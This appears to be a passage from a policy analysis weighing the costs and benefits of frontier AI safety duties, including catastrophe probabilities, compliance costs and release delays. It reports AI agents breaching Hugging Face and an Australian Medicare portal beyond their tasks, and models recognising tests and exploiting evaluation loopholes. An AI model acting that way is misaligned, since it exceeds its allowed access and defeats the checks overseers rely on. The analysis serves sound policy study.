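To add deaths to property damage, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, which the department updates for inflation and income growth. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) justifies this method on the grounds that people already weigh safety against money when they choose jobs and products.

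At $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths come to $710 million, so the two thresholds in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, are fairly consistent. A pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans, would come to $18.5 trillion, not counting economic damage.

The method works best for small risks spread over many people. It becomes unreliable for large risks because nobody can pay more than they have. It also leaves out what a society loses when its institutions collapse.

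### The break-even risk reduction

A duty that costs C a year and affects one kind of harm breaks even when (p₀ − p₁) × L = C, so the break-even risk reduction is C/L. The table applies this formula to the example duty, which is assumed to cost $200 million a year.

| Loss if the harm happens | Equivalent in deaths | Break-even fall in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 70 | 20 percentage points |
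| $10 billion | 700 | 2 points |
| $100 billion | 7,000 | 0.2 points |
| $1 trillion | 70,000 | 0.02 points |

A fall of 0.02 percentage points in the annual probability of a catastrophe would prevent one every 5,000 years on average. A fall of 20 points is possible only if the harm already had at least a 20% chance of happening each year, so the example duty could hardly pay for itself by preventing a single kind of billion-dollar accident.

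An appraiser who cannot estimate the fall in probability directly can still judge whether the break-even figure is plausible by estimating each step that leads to the fall. Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and 80% of this risk comes from models the duty covers. Evaluators have a 30% chance of finding a danger the developer missed, the developer has a 70% chance of acting on the finding, and the fix has a 60% chance of working. Multiplying these gives a fall of about 0.05 percentage points, which is two and a half times the break-even figure. If the evaluators have only a 10% chance of finding the danger, the fall is 0.017 points and the duty costs more than it saves.

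The harm prevented depends heavily on the developer's response, because under the example duty the developer still decides whether to release. The evaluators' success rate may also be falling. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

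### Why the tail decides the result

Most duties affect several harms, from common accidents to the rare, very large losses that statisticians call the tail. Suppose a duty lowers the probability of each of three harms by a tenth. The probabilities are again illustrative.

| Loss | Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss | Benefit of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
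| $50 billion | 0.5% | $250 million | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | $2 billion | $200 million |

The total benefit is $235 million a year, more than the example duty's assumed cost of $200 million. The trillion-dollar catastrophe accounts for 85% of that benefit. If its yearly probability is 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the total benefit drops to $135 million, less than the duty's assumed cost.

Experience can hardly settle whether the annual probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.2%, because a decade would pass without one 99% of the time at the lower rate and 98% of the time at the higher. Two well-informed people can therefore agree about every ordinary accident and still reach opposite conclusions about the duty.

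Rare, very large losses account for most of the expected harm when probability falls more slowly than losses grow, for instance if losses ten times as large are only five times as rare. If they are a hundred times as rare, common accidents account for most of the harm, and the duty has to prevent enough of those to justify its cost.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost

The most concrete evidence on AI agents that escape control comes from two breaches by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, both of which did little measured damage.

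The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists what they reached, including internal credentials, one database, some source-code repositories and five customer datasets that seemed related to benchmark tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, but its disclosure does not say how much this work cost. The company later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had not agreed at the time, and the amount an injured party requests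 is a poor measure of the damage.

In the Australian breach on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, had been assigned to research medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

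Preventing incidents like these cannot by itself justify the cost of the example duty. If we assume each incident costs $10 million, the duty would have to prevent 20 a year to cover its own assumed cost. Even if each cost the $100 million that Hugging Face asked for, the duty would have to prevent two a year.

The duty also probably would not have prevented either breach. Neither involved an ordinary user of a released model, and the Hugging Face breach happened during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. An evaluation just before release can come too late to prevent accidents of this kind. More testing could even cause a few more of them unless evaluators contain the agents well.

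The breaches are better evidence about rare, severe harms. Agents got past real security controls without anyone telling them to attack, so some severe scenarios are more likely than they seemed before. But the breaches don't show how much damage the same failure would do with a more capable agent, or in the computers of a hospital or power grid. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* similarly found that the breach mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

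The record of incidents is probably incomplete, so an appraiser should treat the number of known incidents as a minimum. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion after Hugging Face had contained and disclosed it, though OpenAI disputes unspecified details of that account. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its practices for disclosing misaligned behaviour "need to expand" (CTech).

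### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Because there is so little experience to draw on, many appraisals rely on expert opinion. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 2,500 researchers with papers in leading AI venues. Theirs is the largest survey cited by Jones, a Stanford economist whose work is discussed below. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the mean was above 10%. The mean is well above some of the medians, which suggests that a minority gave very high answers.

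Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks extinction is very unlikely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models his view with a probability of 0.01 for each of two bad scenarios and places it at the bottom of the range among AI experts.

These numbers are hard to use in the benefit formula. They concern existential catastrophe, whereas a duty's main benefit might be preventing disasters that kill thousands. They also cover long or unstated periods. A 5% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.26% a year, but over a century it is about 0.05% a year. Being good at building AI systems also doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting unprecedented disasters. Most importantly, the respondents estimated the size of the risk, but an appraiser also needs to know how much of it a particular duty would remove.

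#### The case that severe outcomes are speculative

Sceptics object that a duty's entire benefit may come from preventing events that nobody has observed. A catastrophe usually requires several steps in sequence. For example, a model has a dangerous capability, its safeguards fail, someone or something uses the capability, and no defence is effective. If each of these four steps has a one in ten chance, the catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance, and a forecaster who imagines the sequence vividly may badly overestimate that probability.

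Some people who favour action accept part of this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the risks of letting AI systems automate AI research. It found them plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence, and called the danger of concentrated power speculative. It favoured measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be low. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that already cause documented harm, such as AI-assisted fraud, from those that are uncertain but could be severe.

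A speculative risk can still justify a duty if its probability is high enough. If the example duty would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it covers its assumed cost when the baseline probability is at least 0.2% a year. Someone who estimates that probability at 1% should therefore support the duty, while someone who estimates it at 0.01% should reject it unless it has other benefits.

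The sceptics' objection is stronger when the imagined loss is extinction. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $14.2 million each gives $4.8 quadrillion. The example duty would then cover its assumed cost if it lowered the yearly chance of everyone's death by one in 24 million. No test could confirm or rule out an effect that small, so this kind of calculation could justify almost any safety measure. This is one reason some decision rules do not rely on a single probability.

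### Jones on spending against existential risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, comparable spending might be reasonable. Jones concedes that the analogy is limited and that the 4% was not necessarily the right amount.

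In his model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. The baseline assumptions are:

- Without any spending, the risk is 1%, and it arrives after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person.
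- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage fall in the risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk, and V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With η at 0.01, δ at 1% and V at 180, which Jones considers cautious values, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so spending of nearly 2% of GDP would be justified.

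In the full model, the best level of spending is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP a year in the baseline. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of the simulations. The best amount was zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the initial risk to 0.1%, with the other baseline values unchanged, also reduces the best amount to zero.

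In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

The larger percentages are difficult to reconcile with the paper's own value of life. At $10 million a life, removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, at the paper's figure of $85,000 for yearly GDP per head, and would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000. The model's risk reduction seems to be based on ten years of spending, but its cost on only one. Until someone resolves this, the percentages are not a sound basis for a budget.

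Jones's simpler point does not depend on them. People value their lives so highly that reducing even a 1% risk is worth a lot, so a measure that does this cheaply is worth its cost. The example duty, at an assumed $200 million a year, would cost less than a thousandth of 1% of Gilson's figure for GDP. However, Jones assumed how well spending works rather than estimating it from a real safety measure, so his results cannot show whether independent evaluations are cheap and effective.

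Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Even at LeCun's low probabilities, they find that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. But they assume that this payment makes the benefits of AI certain, so a duty that removes only a small part of the risk is worth far less.

Neither result depends on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think cost-benefit analysis is a better guide for democratic governments, because the longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

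### Benefits that do not depend on a catastrophe

A duty can be worthwhile even if catastrophe was never likely, because it also produces information. IFP argues that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast the pace of AI progress, and that open letters and companies' private studies are not enough. Evaluation results could ease the evidence dilemma by helping a government avoid expensive mistakes, whether from regulating too much or too little. IFP gives a ban on new data centres as an example of a poorly reasoned reaction to public alarm.

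Information has value only if it might change a decision. If the results gave a government a 5% chance each year of avoiding a $2 billion mistake, they would be worth $100 million a year, or half of the example duty's assumed cost. The 5% and $2 billion figures are invented for illustration. An appraiser who claims this benefit should be able to name the decision and the results that would change it. The benefit also depends on someone in government seeing the results, so a duty that leaves them with the developer provides much less of it.

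Earlier detection of faults is easier to document. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Had the agency known, it could have looked for the flaw in its portal weeks earlier. PM&C judged the timing and method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. Anthropic, whose models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, said that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have revealed the problem sooner. CTech reported that Anthropic later said monitoring had existed but was not set up for that scenario, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

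These cases support monitoring and prompt reporting more than they support the example duty. An evaluator who tests a model for a few weeks before release will find some faults early, but will not notice what an agent does during routine operation three months before release.

Public trust is the least certain of these benefits. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek that trust in AI had fallen "perhaps to an all-time low", and linked the fall to the agent incidents. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that AI did not yet have the governance it needed to deserve the public's trust. Bengio and colleagues say that failures can erode trust and slow the adoption of useful systems. The gain could be large if a duty made people willing to use AI where it helps them, but these opinions about the problem do not measure a duty's effect on it. Mandatory disclosure might even lower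 trust at first by making more faults public. An appraiser should leave trust out of the main total and mention it separately, unless survey or adoption data support a figure.

### What would show that a duty worked

Catastrophes are so rare that even a very successful duty would not noticeably change their number. To judge whether a duty works, an appraiser has to look at more frequent events that plausibly lead to catastrophes. For the example duty, useful measures include how many serious faults the independent evaluators found that the developer's own tests had missed, how many of these the developer fixed before release, and how often a model later caused an incident that the evaluators should have predicted.

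The number of reported incidents is a misleading measure by itself, because a duty that makes companies look harder and report more will raise it even if agents are behaving better. The Medicare breach, for example, would not have appeared in statistics for June 2026 because OpenAI had not yet found it. To correct for this, an independent reviewer could use the same method to search random samples of agent logs from before and after the duty began, and compare the number of serious incidents per million runs.

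A comparison group would help separate the duty's effect from everything else that changed. Researchers could compare developers just above a legal threshold with those just below it, or developers that came under a duty early with those that came under it later. Both comparisons are difficult with large language models. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, smaller developers build less capable ones, and a company that changes its testing to satisfy California will probably use the same model everywhere. The models also change every few months, and developers have made large voluntary changes to their safety practices in response to the 2026 incidents.

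The laws are also so new that a before-and-after comparison of harm would have less than a year of data under any American statute.

A regulator could make it easier to estimate the duty's effect later by randomly choosing, from the start, which new models get longer and more demanding tests. It could then record how many serious faults appear in each group during the following year. Assuming the eight developers each release three major models a year, it would have 24 models a year to compare. That is probably enough to detect a large difference in common faults within a few years, but far too few to measure any effect on catastrophes.

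## Counting the direct costs of compliance

The break-even figures for the example duty depend on an assumed cost of $25 million a year for each of eight developers. To check that assumption, an appraiser has to list what the duty would make a developer do or buy, then price each item.

### What to count

Six items make up most of the direct cost:

- Staff time. Engineers set up the model for testing, and other employees write reports and answer the regulator's questions.
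- Computation. Every test runs the model, often thousands of times.
- Outside evaluators. The developer pays for their work and sometimes for specialists such as virologists.
- Security. Outside access to an unreleased model opens a new route for theft, so the developer may need a controlled site or separate systems.
- Legal advice. Lawyers work out what the developer must file and what it may redact.
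- The regulator's budget. Officials have to read the reports and act on them.

Some payments only transfer money. If developers pay a fee that funds the regulator, as in New York, the appraiser should count either the fee or the regulator's budget, but not both. Fines use up no resources, so they don't belong in the total.

Overlapping laws can also cause double counting. Because the three state laws are so similar, an appraiser should count the cost of the shared work once, then add the cost of each state's extra requirements. The largest addition is probably Illinois's annual audit.

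The cost of fixing faults is easier to miss. The $25 million covers only evaluation, but the benefit calculation for the example duty assumed that developers often act on what evaluators find. An appraisal that includes the benefit of these fixes must also include their cost, which may include more training, new safeguards or extra monitoring staff.

In other industries, changing a product to comply with regulation has sometimes been very expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites estimates that quality requirements account for 23% of what nuclear plants pay for concrete and 41% of what they pay for steel.

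How much a developer has to change depends on its current practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) examines a duty to submit a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Every developer would pay for the documentation, but only those that do not already manage risk to a high standard would also pay for better risk management.

### How an official estimate works

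Government agencies usually estimate the cost of a reporting duty as

cost = hours per firm × hourly wage × number of firms

The closest official example for frontier AI is a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to companies that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model or owned very large computing clusters. Every quarter, they would have told the bureau their plans for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer its questions about subjects such as security, ownership of model weights and safety test results.

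The bureau expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year and thought that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about two months of one person's time. The bureau did not give an hourly wage or convert the hours to dollars. At an assumed $100 an hour, the total cost would be $500,000 a year, or about $33,000 per company.

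Industry groups thought the estimate was far too low. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) said the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reached a similar view after surveying its members, as did SIIA (2024), an association of software and information companies, based on its members' experience. None offered its own figure. All three wanted less frequent reports, which gave them a reason to stress the burden, but the bureau had not explained how it arrived at 5,000 hours.

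The Chamber gave specific reasons, listing the teams that would have to contribute to each report, including those that run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. But it mistook 333 hours for the bureau's maximum for each company. That figure is closer to a minimum, because 5,000 hours shared among five companies would be 1,000 each.

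Peko Wan, a critic who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, told the trade publication PYMNTS that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year, enough to pay three or four full-time employees at $100 an hour. This is an outsider's guess, since Wan's company does not train frontier models.

Official estimates of paperwork generally have a poor record. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them and found that 76 did not convert hours into dollars. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went in both directions, raising every official figure would not correct them.

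#### Asking language models for the hours

One analyst instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play the role of a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with the bureau's rule and two sets of California privacy rules. The models' estimates were consistently well above the official ones. For the risk assessments that California requires of businesses handling personal data, Claude's and Grok's answers implied costs about ten times the state's estimate.

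These results are weak evidence that the official figures are wrong. The models had no timesheets or invoices, and the analyst did not compare their answers with the hours companies actually worked. Telling a model to act as a compliance officer may also raise its estimate. The agreement between the three models adds little evidence because they were trained on much the same text, which probably included industry complaints about regulation.

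The analyst also seems to have inflated both the official and AI-generated dollar totals by a factor of about ten. California estimated that its risk assessments would cost about $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, or less than $0.8 billion over ten years. The analyst converted these figures into $4.4 billion to $7 billion. The totals are therefore unreliable, though the ratios between them may still be valid.

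### Why privacy figures do not transfer

People debating AI regulation often cite cost figures from privacy law, such as California's estimate that initial compliance with its Consumer Privacy Act would cost $55 billion. Totals like this are large mainly because so many businesses have to comply.

Economists working for California estimated the cost of privacy risk assessments by assuming that each business would need 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Their estimates of the total for the first year ranged from $89 million to $354 million, which implies between about 13,000 and 52,000 businesses. The highest total is well above the $200 million a year assumed for the example duty, even though each business would pay less than a three-thousandth of $25 million.

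The cost per business does not carry over to model developers either. Eight developers at $6,768 each would pay about $54,000 in total, which would not cover one serious evaluation of a frontier model. A developer under the example duty has to pay experts to find out what a new system can do, while an ordinary business assessing its use of personal data mostly has to describe what it does and why.

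The two kinds of cost also change differently over time. California's economists expected compliance in later years to cost 15% to 30% as much as in the first, because businesses would mostly update existing assessments. A frontier developer can reuse its test software and report templates, but each major model needs a new round of testing.

### What evaluations cost

The best public price data covers automated tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard programme spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. The average cost was $1.84 per run, or about $4,400 to test one model on all nine benchmarks.

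Costs vary widely around the average. One run of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, cost up to $2,829. In separate experiments, the cost of identical tasks could differ 33-fold depending on how researchers set up the agent. Spending more did not always improve results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577 and another completed 42% for $171. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to pay for several setups, because they cannot tell from the price which will work best.

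#### Repeated runs

Agents are inconsistent, so running each task once does not measure their performance very reliably. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. Hugging Face calculates that running everything in the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

Safety tests may need far more repetition than that, because a rare failure can still be dangerous. If an agent tries to disable its monitoring in one run out of 100, an evaluator needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This costs about $550 per task at $1.84 a run, or $30,000 for a long task at $100 a run.

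Researchers can shorten simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more with little change in how models rank. For agent benchmarks, the best methods achieve reductions by a factor of only two to three and a half. These methods are designed to preserve rankings, but a safety evaluator may care most about a few unusual failures that a shortened test would leave out.

These prices are for benchmarks that measure ability. Testing safeguards requires different work, in which skilled people try to get a model to help with an attack. Someone also has to design the tasks before a test can be run. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research papers, costs about $9,500 to run once, excluding the labour of writing its 8,316 grading criteria.

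#### Expert-led trials

Human experts can cost more than the computation. The evaluation group METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. The experts made 71 attempts, each limited to eight hours. That is up to 568 hours of skilled work, or about $114,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, excluding recruitment and supervision.

A trial of whether a model helps novices do laboratory biology would also need a comparison group without the model, a suitable laboratory and safety staff. Reliable prices for such trials are scarce. Their cost may be the most uncertain item in the estimate, since the number a developer needs in a year might range from none to several.

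In a short talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier offers a rough guess that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". Cottier also reports that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, so repeating last year's tests on a model of last year's ability quickly gets cheaper. But the newest models do better the longer they run, so finding the limits of each new one remains expensive.

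### Figures for the enacted laws

No government or company appears to have published an estimate of what developers spend to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois act or the EU's code of practice. California's fiscal analyses cover only the state's own costs.

The costs to government are small. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's proposals for implementing SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services would get two posts and $618,000 a year to receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries, and the Department of Justice would get eight posts and $2.2 million in the first year. A similar combined budget of about $2.8 million would add 1.4% to the $200 million assumed for the example duty, though a regulator that had to judge technical evaluations would probably need more specialists.

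Earlier forecasts were right about the rough size of this total but not about which agency would spend it. In September 2025, the California Legislature expected costs in the low millions of dollars at the Office of Emergency Services and at least the low hundreds of thousands at the Department of Justice, nearly the reverse of the later proposals. A month earlier, when the bill still required audits and had the attorney general handle incident reports, California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gave the Department of Justice's estimate as eight posts and about $2 million a year. Legislators later dropped the audits and moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, yet the department's figures hardly changed. They may reflect the smallest team the department considers workable more than the amount of work the law requires.

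Developers' statements suggest that SB 53 adds little to what the leading companies already spend. Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Three business groups that wanted amendments objected to quarterly summaries they considered unnecessary and to million-dollar fines for paperwork errors, but the analysis quotes no cost estimate from them.

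The price of an independent audit is harder to estimate. Brundage (2026) observes in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts, consumer products or food supply chains. A mature audit market would provide invoices on which to base an estimate, but the first mandatory audits in Illinois are not due until 2028. If only a few firms are qualified to do them, early prices could be high.

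### Is $25 million plausible?

Without direct evidence, an appraiser can estimate the cost of compliance by adding up its parts. The table does this for one developer that releases three major models a year. In the low case, the reporting hours come from the Commerce Department's estimate and the computing cost comes from the leaderboard with eight repeats. All other inputs, including every wage, are assumptions.

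| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time for reports | 333 hours at $100: $0.03 million | 8,000 hours at $200: $1.6 million |
| Computation for tests | $36,000 per model: $0.1 million | 100 times as much: $10.7 million |
| Outside evaluators | 5 people at $300,000: $1.5 million | 30 people at $300,000: $9 million |
| Expert-led trials | One at $0.5 million | Three at $2 million: $6 million |
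| Security for outside access | $0.2 million | $3 million |
| Legal advice | 500 hours at $800: $0.4 million | 2,500 hours at $800: $2 million |
| Total per year | $2.7 million | $32.3 million |

The assumed $25 million is therefore plausible for a demanding evaluation but high for a routine one. Even if reporting took ten times as many hours as the Commerce Department estimated and the work cost $400 an hour, a company would spend only $1.3 million a year on reports, far less than the assumed amount.

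If the low case were right for all eight developers, the example duty would cost about $22 million a year, and its break-even reduction in the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would fall from 0.02 percentage points to about 0.002. In the high case, the duty would cost about $258 million a year and the break-even reduction would be 0.026 percentage points. The uncertainty about direct costs is large but matters less than the uncertainty about catastrophe. Moving from $25 million per developer to the high case raises the break-even reduction by less than a third, while experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

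Keeping the $25 million figure is reasonable because it makes the duty harder to justify, at least on direct costs. The figure would be too low if the duty also required developers to protect their weights against foreign intelligence services, which could mean rebuilding data centres and vetting staff. It also leaves out the cost of delaying model releases.

An agency could replace most of these assumptions with data within a year. It could require the eight developers to record the hours, computing bills and outside fees for each evaluation, and to list separately the work they would have done anyway. It could then publish the averages without revealing any one company's spending.

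### Letting AI do the compliance work

Compliance may become cheaper as AI improves. *Automated Compliance* argues that AI agents will be able to do many of the tasks that safety laws require, such as running evaluations, searching for flaws in other models, drafting transparency reports, monitoring for incidents and corresponding with regulators. Some developers already use models to attack other models in safety testing. A cost estimate based on the labour that compliance requires today could therefore be too high for a duty that lasts ten years.

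The compliance costs of the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule on power station emissions, also turned out much lower than officials had predicted, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. But if a legislature imposes a costly duty because it expects compliance to become cheaper, the savings might arrive late.

*Automated Compliance* proposes to deal with this through an automatability trigger, a clause that delays a duty until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Its example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test existed which

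- could tell whether the law covered a given model;
- was wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation; and
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

The trigger would cap the cost of compliance for every company, whereas a compute threshold is only meant to limit the duty to companies that can afford it. With the trigger in place, software companies would also know that a market for such tests was coming. The paper suggests that a regulator could reward developers for using an approved tool, for instance with fewer inspections, provided they did not feed the tool misleading information.

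The main danger, as the paper acknowledges, is that the duty starts too late. An AI system that can judge whether another model gives useful help with a pathogen probably needs to know a lot of biology itself, so the dangerous ability could easily arrive before the system that tests for it. The accuracy requirement could add further delay. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. Far fewer exist, and nobody should create them for the purpose.

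At the price cap of $10,000 per evaluation, a developer evaluating three models a year would pay $30,000, about a thousandth of the example duty's assumed cost. A legislature that thought the risk justified spending millions would not need to wait for the price to fall that low. It makes more sense to use a trigger for smaller developers and apply the duty to the largest ones from the start.

Automation would also leave many costs in place. AI agents cannot guard a data centre, and some tests need human participants because they measure what a person can do with the model's help. In the high case above, computation, expert-led trials and security make up about $20 million of the $32 million total, and AI evaluators would add to the computing bill. In the low case, these three items are less than a third of the total, so automation would save proportionally more on the lightest duties, which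 are already cheap. Automation would not shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a legal requirement to hold a model back for six months.

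## Estimating delay and lost innovation

Nobody outside the company can use a finished model while it awaits evaluation. The example duty's assumed cost of $25 million a year per developer excludes the cost of this delay, which could be much larger than the cost of the tests. A duty may also prevent some projects from starting and shift researchers from new capabilities to safety work.

An appraiser should estimate the effects of delayed releases, abandoned projects and research redirected to safety separately because they need different evidence. An appraiser can measure a delay by comparing a model's planned and actual release dates. Nobody can observe a model that a company decided not to build, so estimates of abandoned projects have to rely on evidence from other industries. Research redirected to safety still produces something, so the loss is only the difference between its value and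 the value of the work it replaced.

### What a late release costs

The yearly cost of late releases is

delay cost = delayed releases × months of delay × monthly value of the improvement

In the earlier calculations, the eight developers release 24 major models a year between them. Suppose that evaluators finish eight of these while the developer is still preparing the launch, so that the duty delays the other 16. If each of those waits half a month and each model's improvement is worth $250 million a month, the delay costs 16 × 0.5 × $250 million, or $2 billion a year. This is ten times the compliance bill of $200 million, but both figures rest on assumptions.

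The loss from delaying a new model is only the value of its improvement over the existing one, which customers can keep using. Suppose customers get $1 billion of value a month from the current model and would get $1.25 billion a month from its successor. A half-month delay would cost them $125 million. Counting the successor's full value would put the loss at $625 million, five times too much.

Here, "the existing model" means the best one available from any developer. If a company's customers switch to an equally good rival during the wait, the rival gains the sales the company loses, so society loses little. The assumed $250 million a month would fit a model that ten million people each valued at $25 a month more than the best alternative. That is plausible for a large advance by a leading developer, but high for a model that only catches up with its competitors.

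With $2 billion added to the compliance bill, the duty would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.22 percentage points to break even, up from 0.02. In the earlier step-by-step example, where evaluators had a 30% chance of finding a danger the developer had missed, the duty lowered that yearly chance by only 0.05 points, a benefit of about $500 million a year. With that benefit, the duty would break even only if it delayed each release by about two days or less.

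The table shows how the yearly cost for 16 releases changes with the length of the delay and the assumed value of the improvement.

| Delay per release | $50 million a month | $250 million a month | $1 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | $53 million | $267 million | $1.1 billion |
| Half a month | $400 million | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Two months | $1.6 billion | $8 billion | $32 billion |

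Legislators can change the length of the delay more easily than the other inputs. Evaluators could start on a near-final version of the model while the developer finishes its own tests, then check that the last changes did not affect their results. A statute could also set a deadline for the evaluators, so that a shortage of qualified firms does not hold up releases.

The $2 billion estimate applies only if work on the next model keeps to its original schedule. If every wait also pushed back the start of the next project, the delays would add up. A developer with two delayed releases a year would be five months behind after five years, and the cost for all eight developers would reach $20 billion a year. Developers usually work on the next model while they test the last one, so such a buildup is unlikely under the example duty, but it would be more likely if developers needed permission before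 training.

Longer reviews may also make products safer. *Longer Review Times Associated With Fewer Adverse Events for High-Risk Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) describes an analysis of devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2000 and 2010. Devices that spent longer in review had fewer reports of adverse events in their first four years on the market, and a smaller share of those reports involved serious injury or death. But this is a correlation, and other differences between the devices may have affected both review time and safety.

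#### First-of-a-kind products

An average delay can understate the delay for the most original products. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first device of each kind to seek FDA approval with similar devices that came later. The sample covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first devices waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the later ones, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months.

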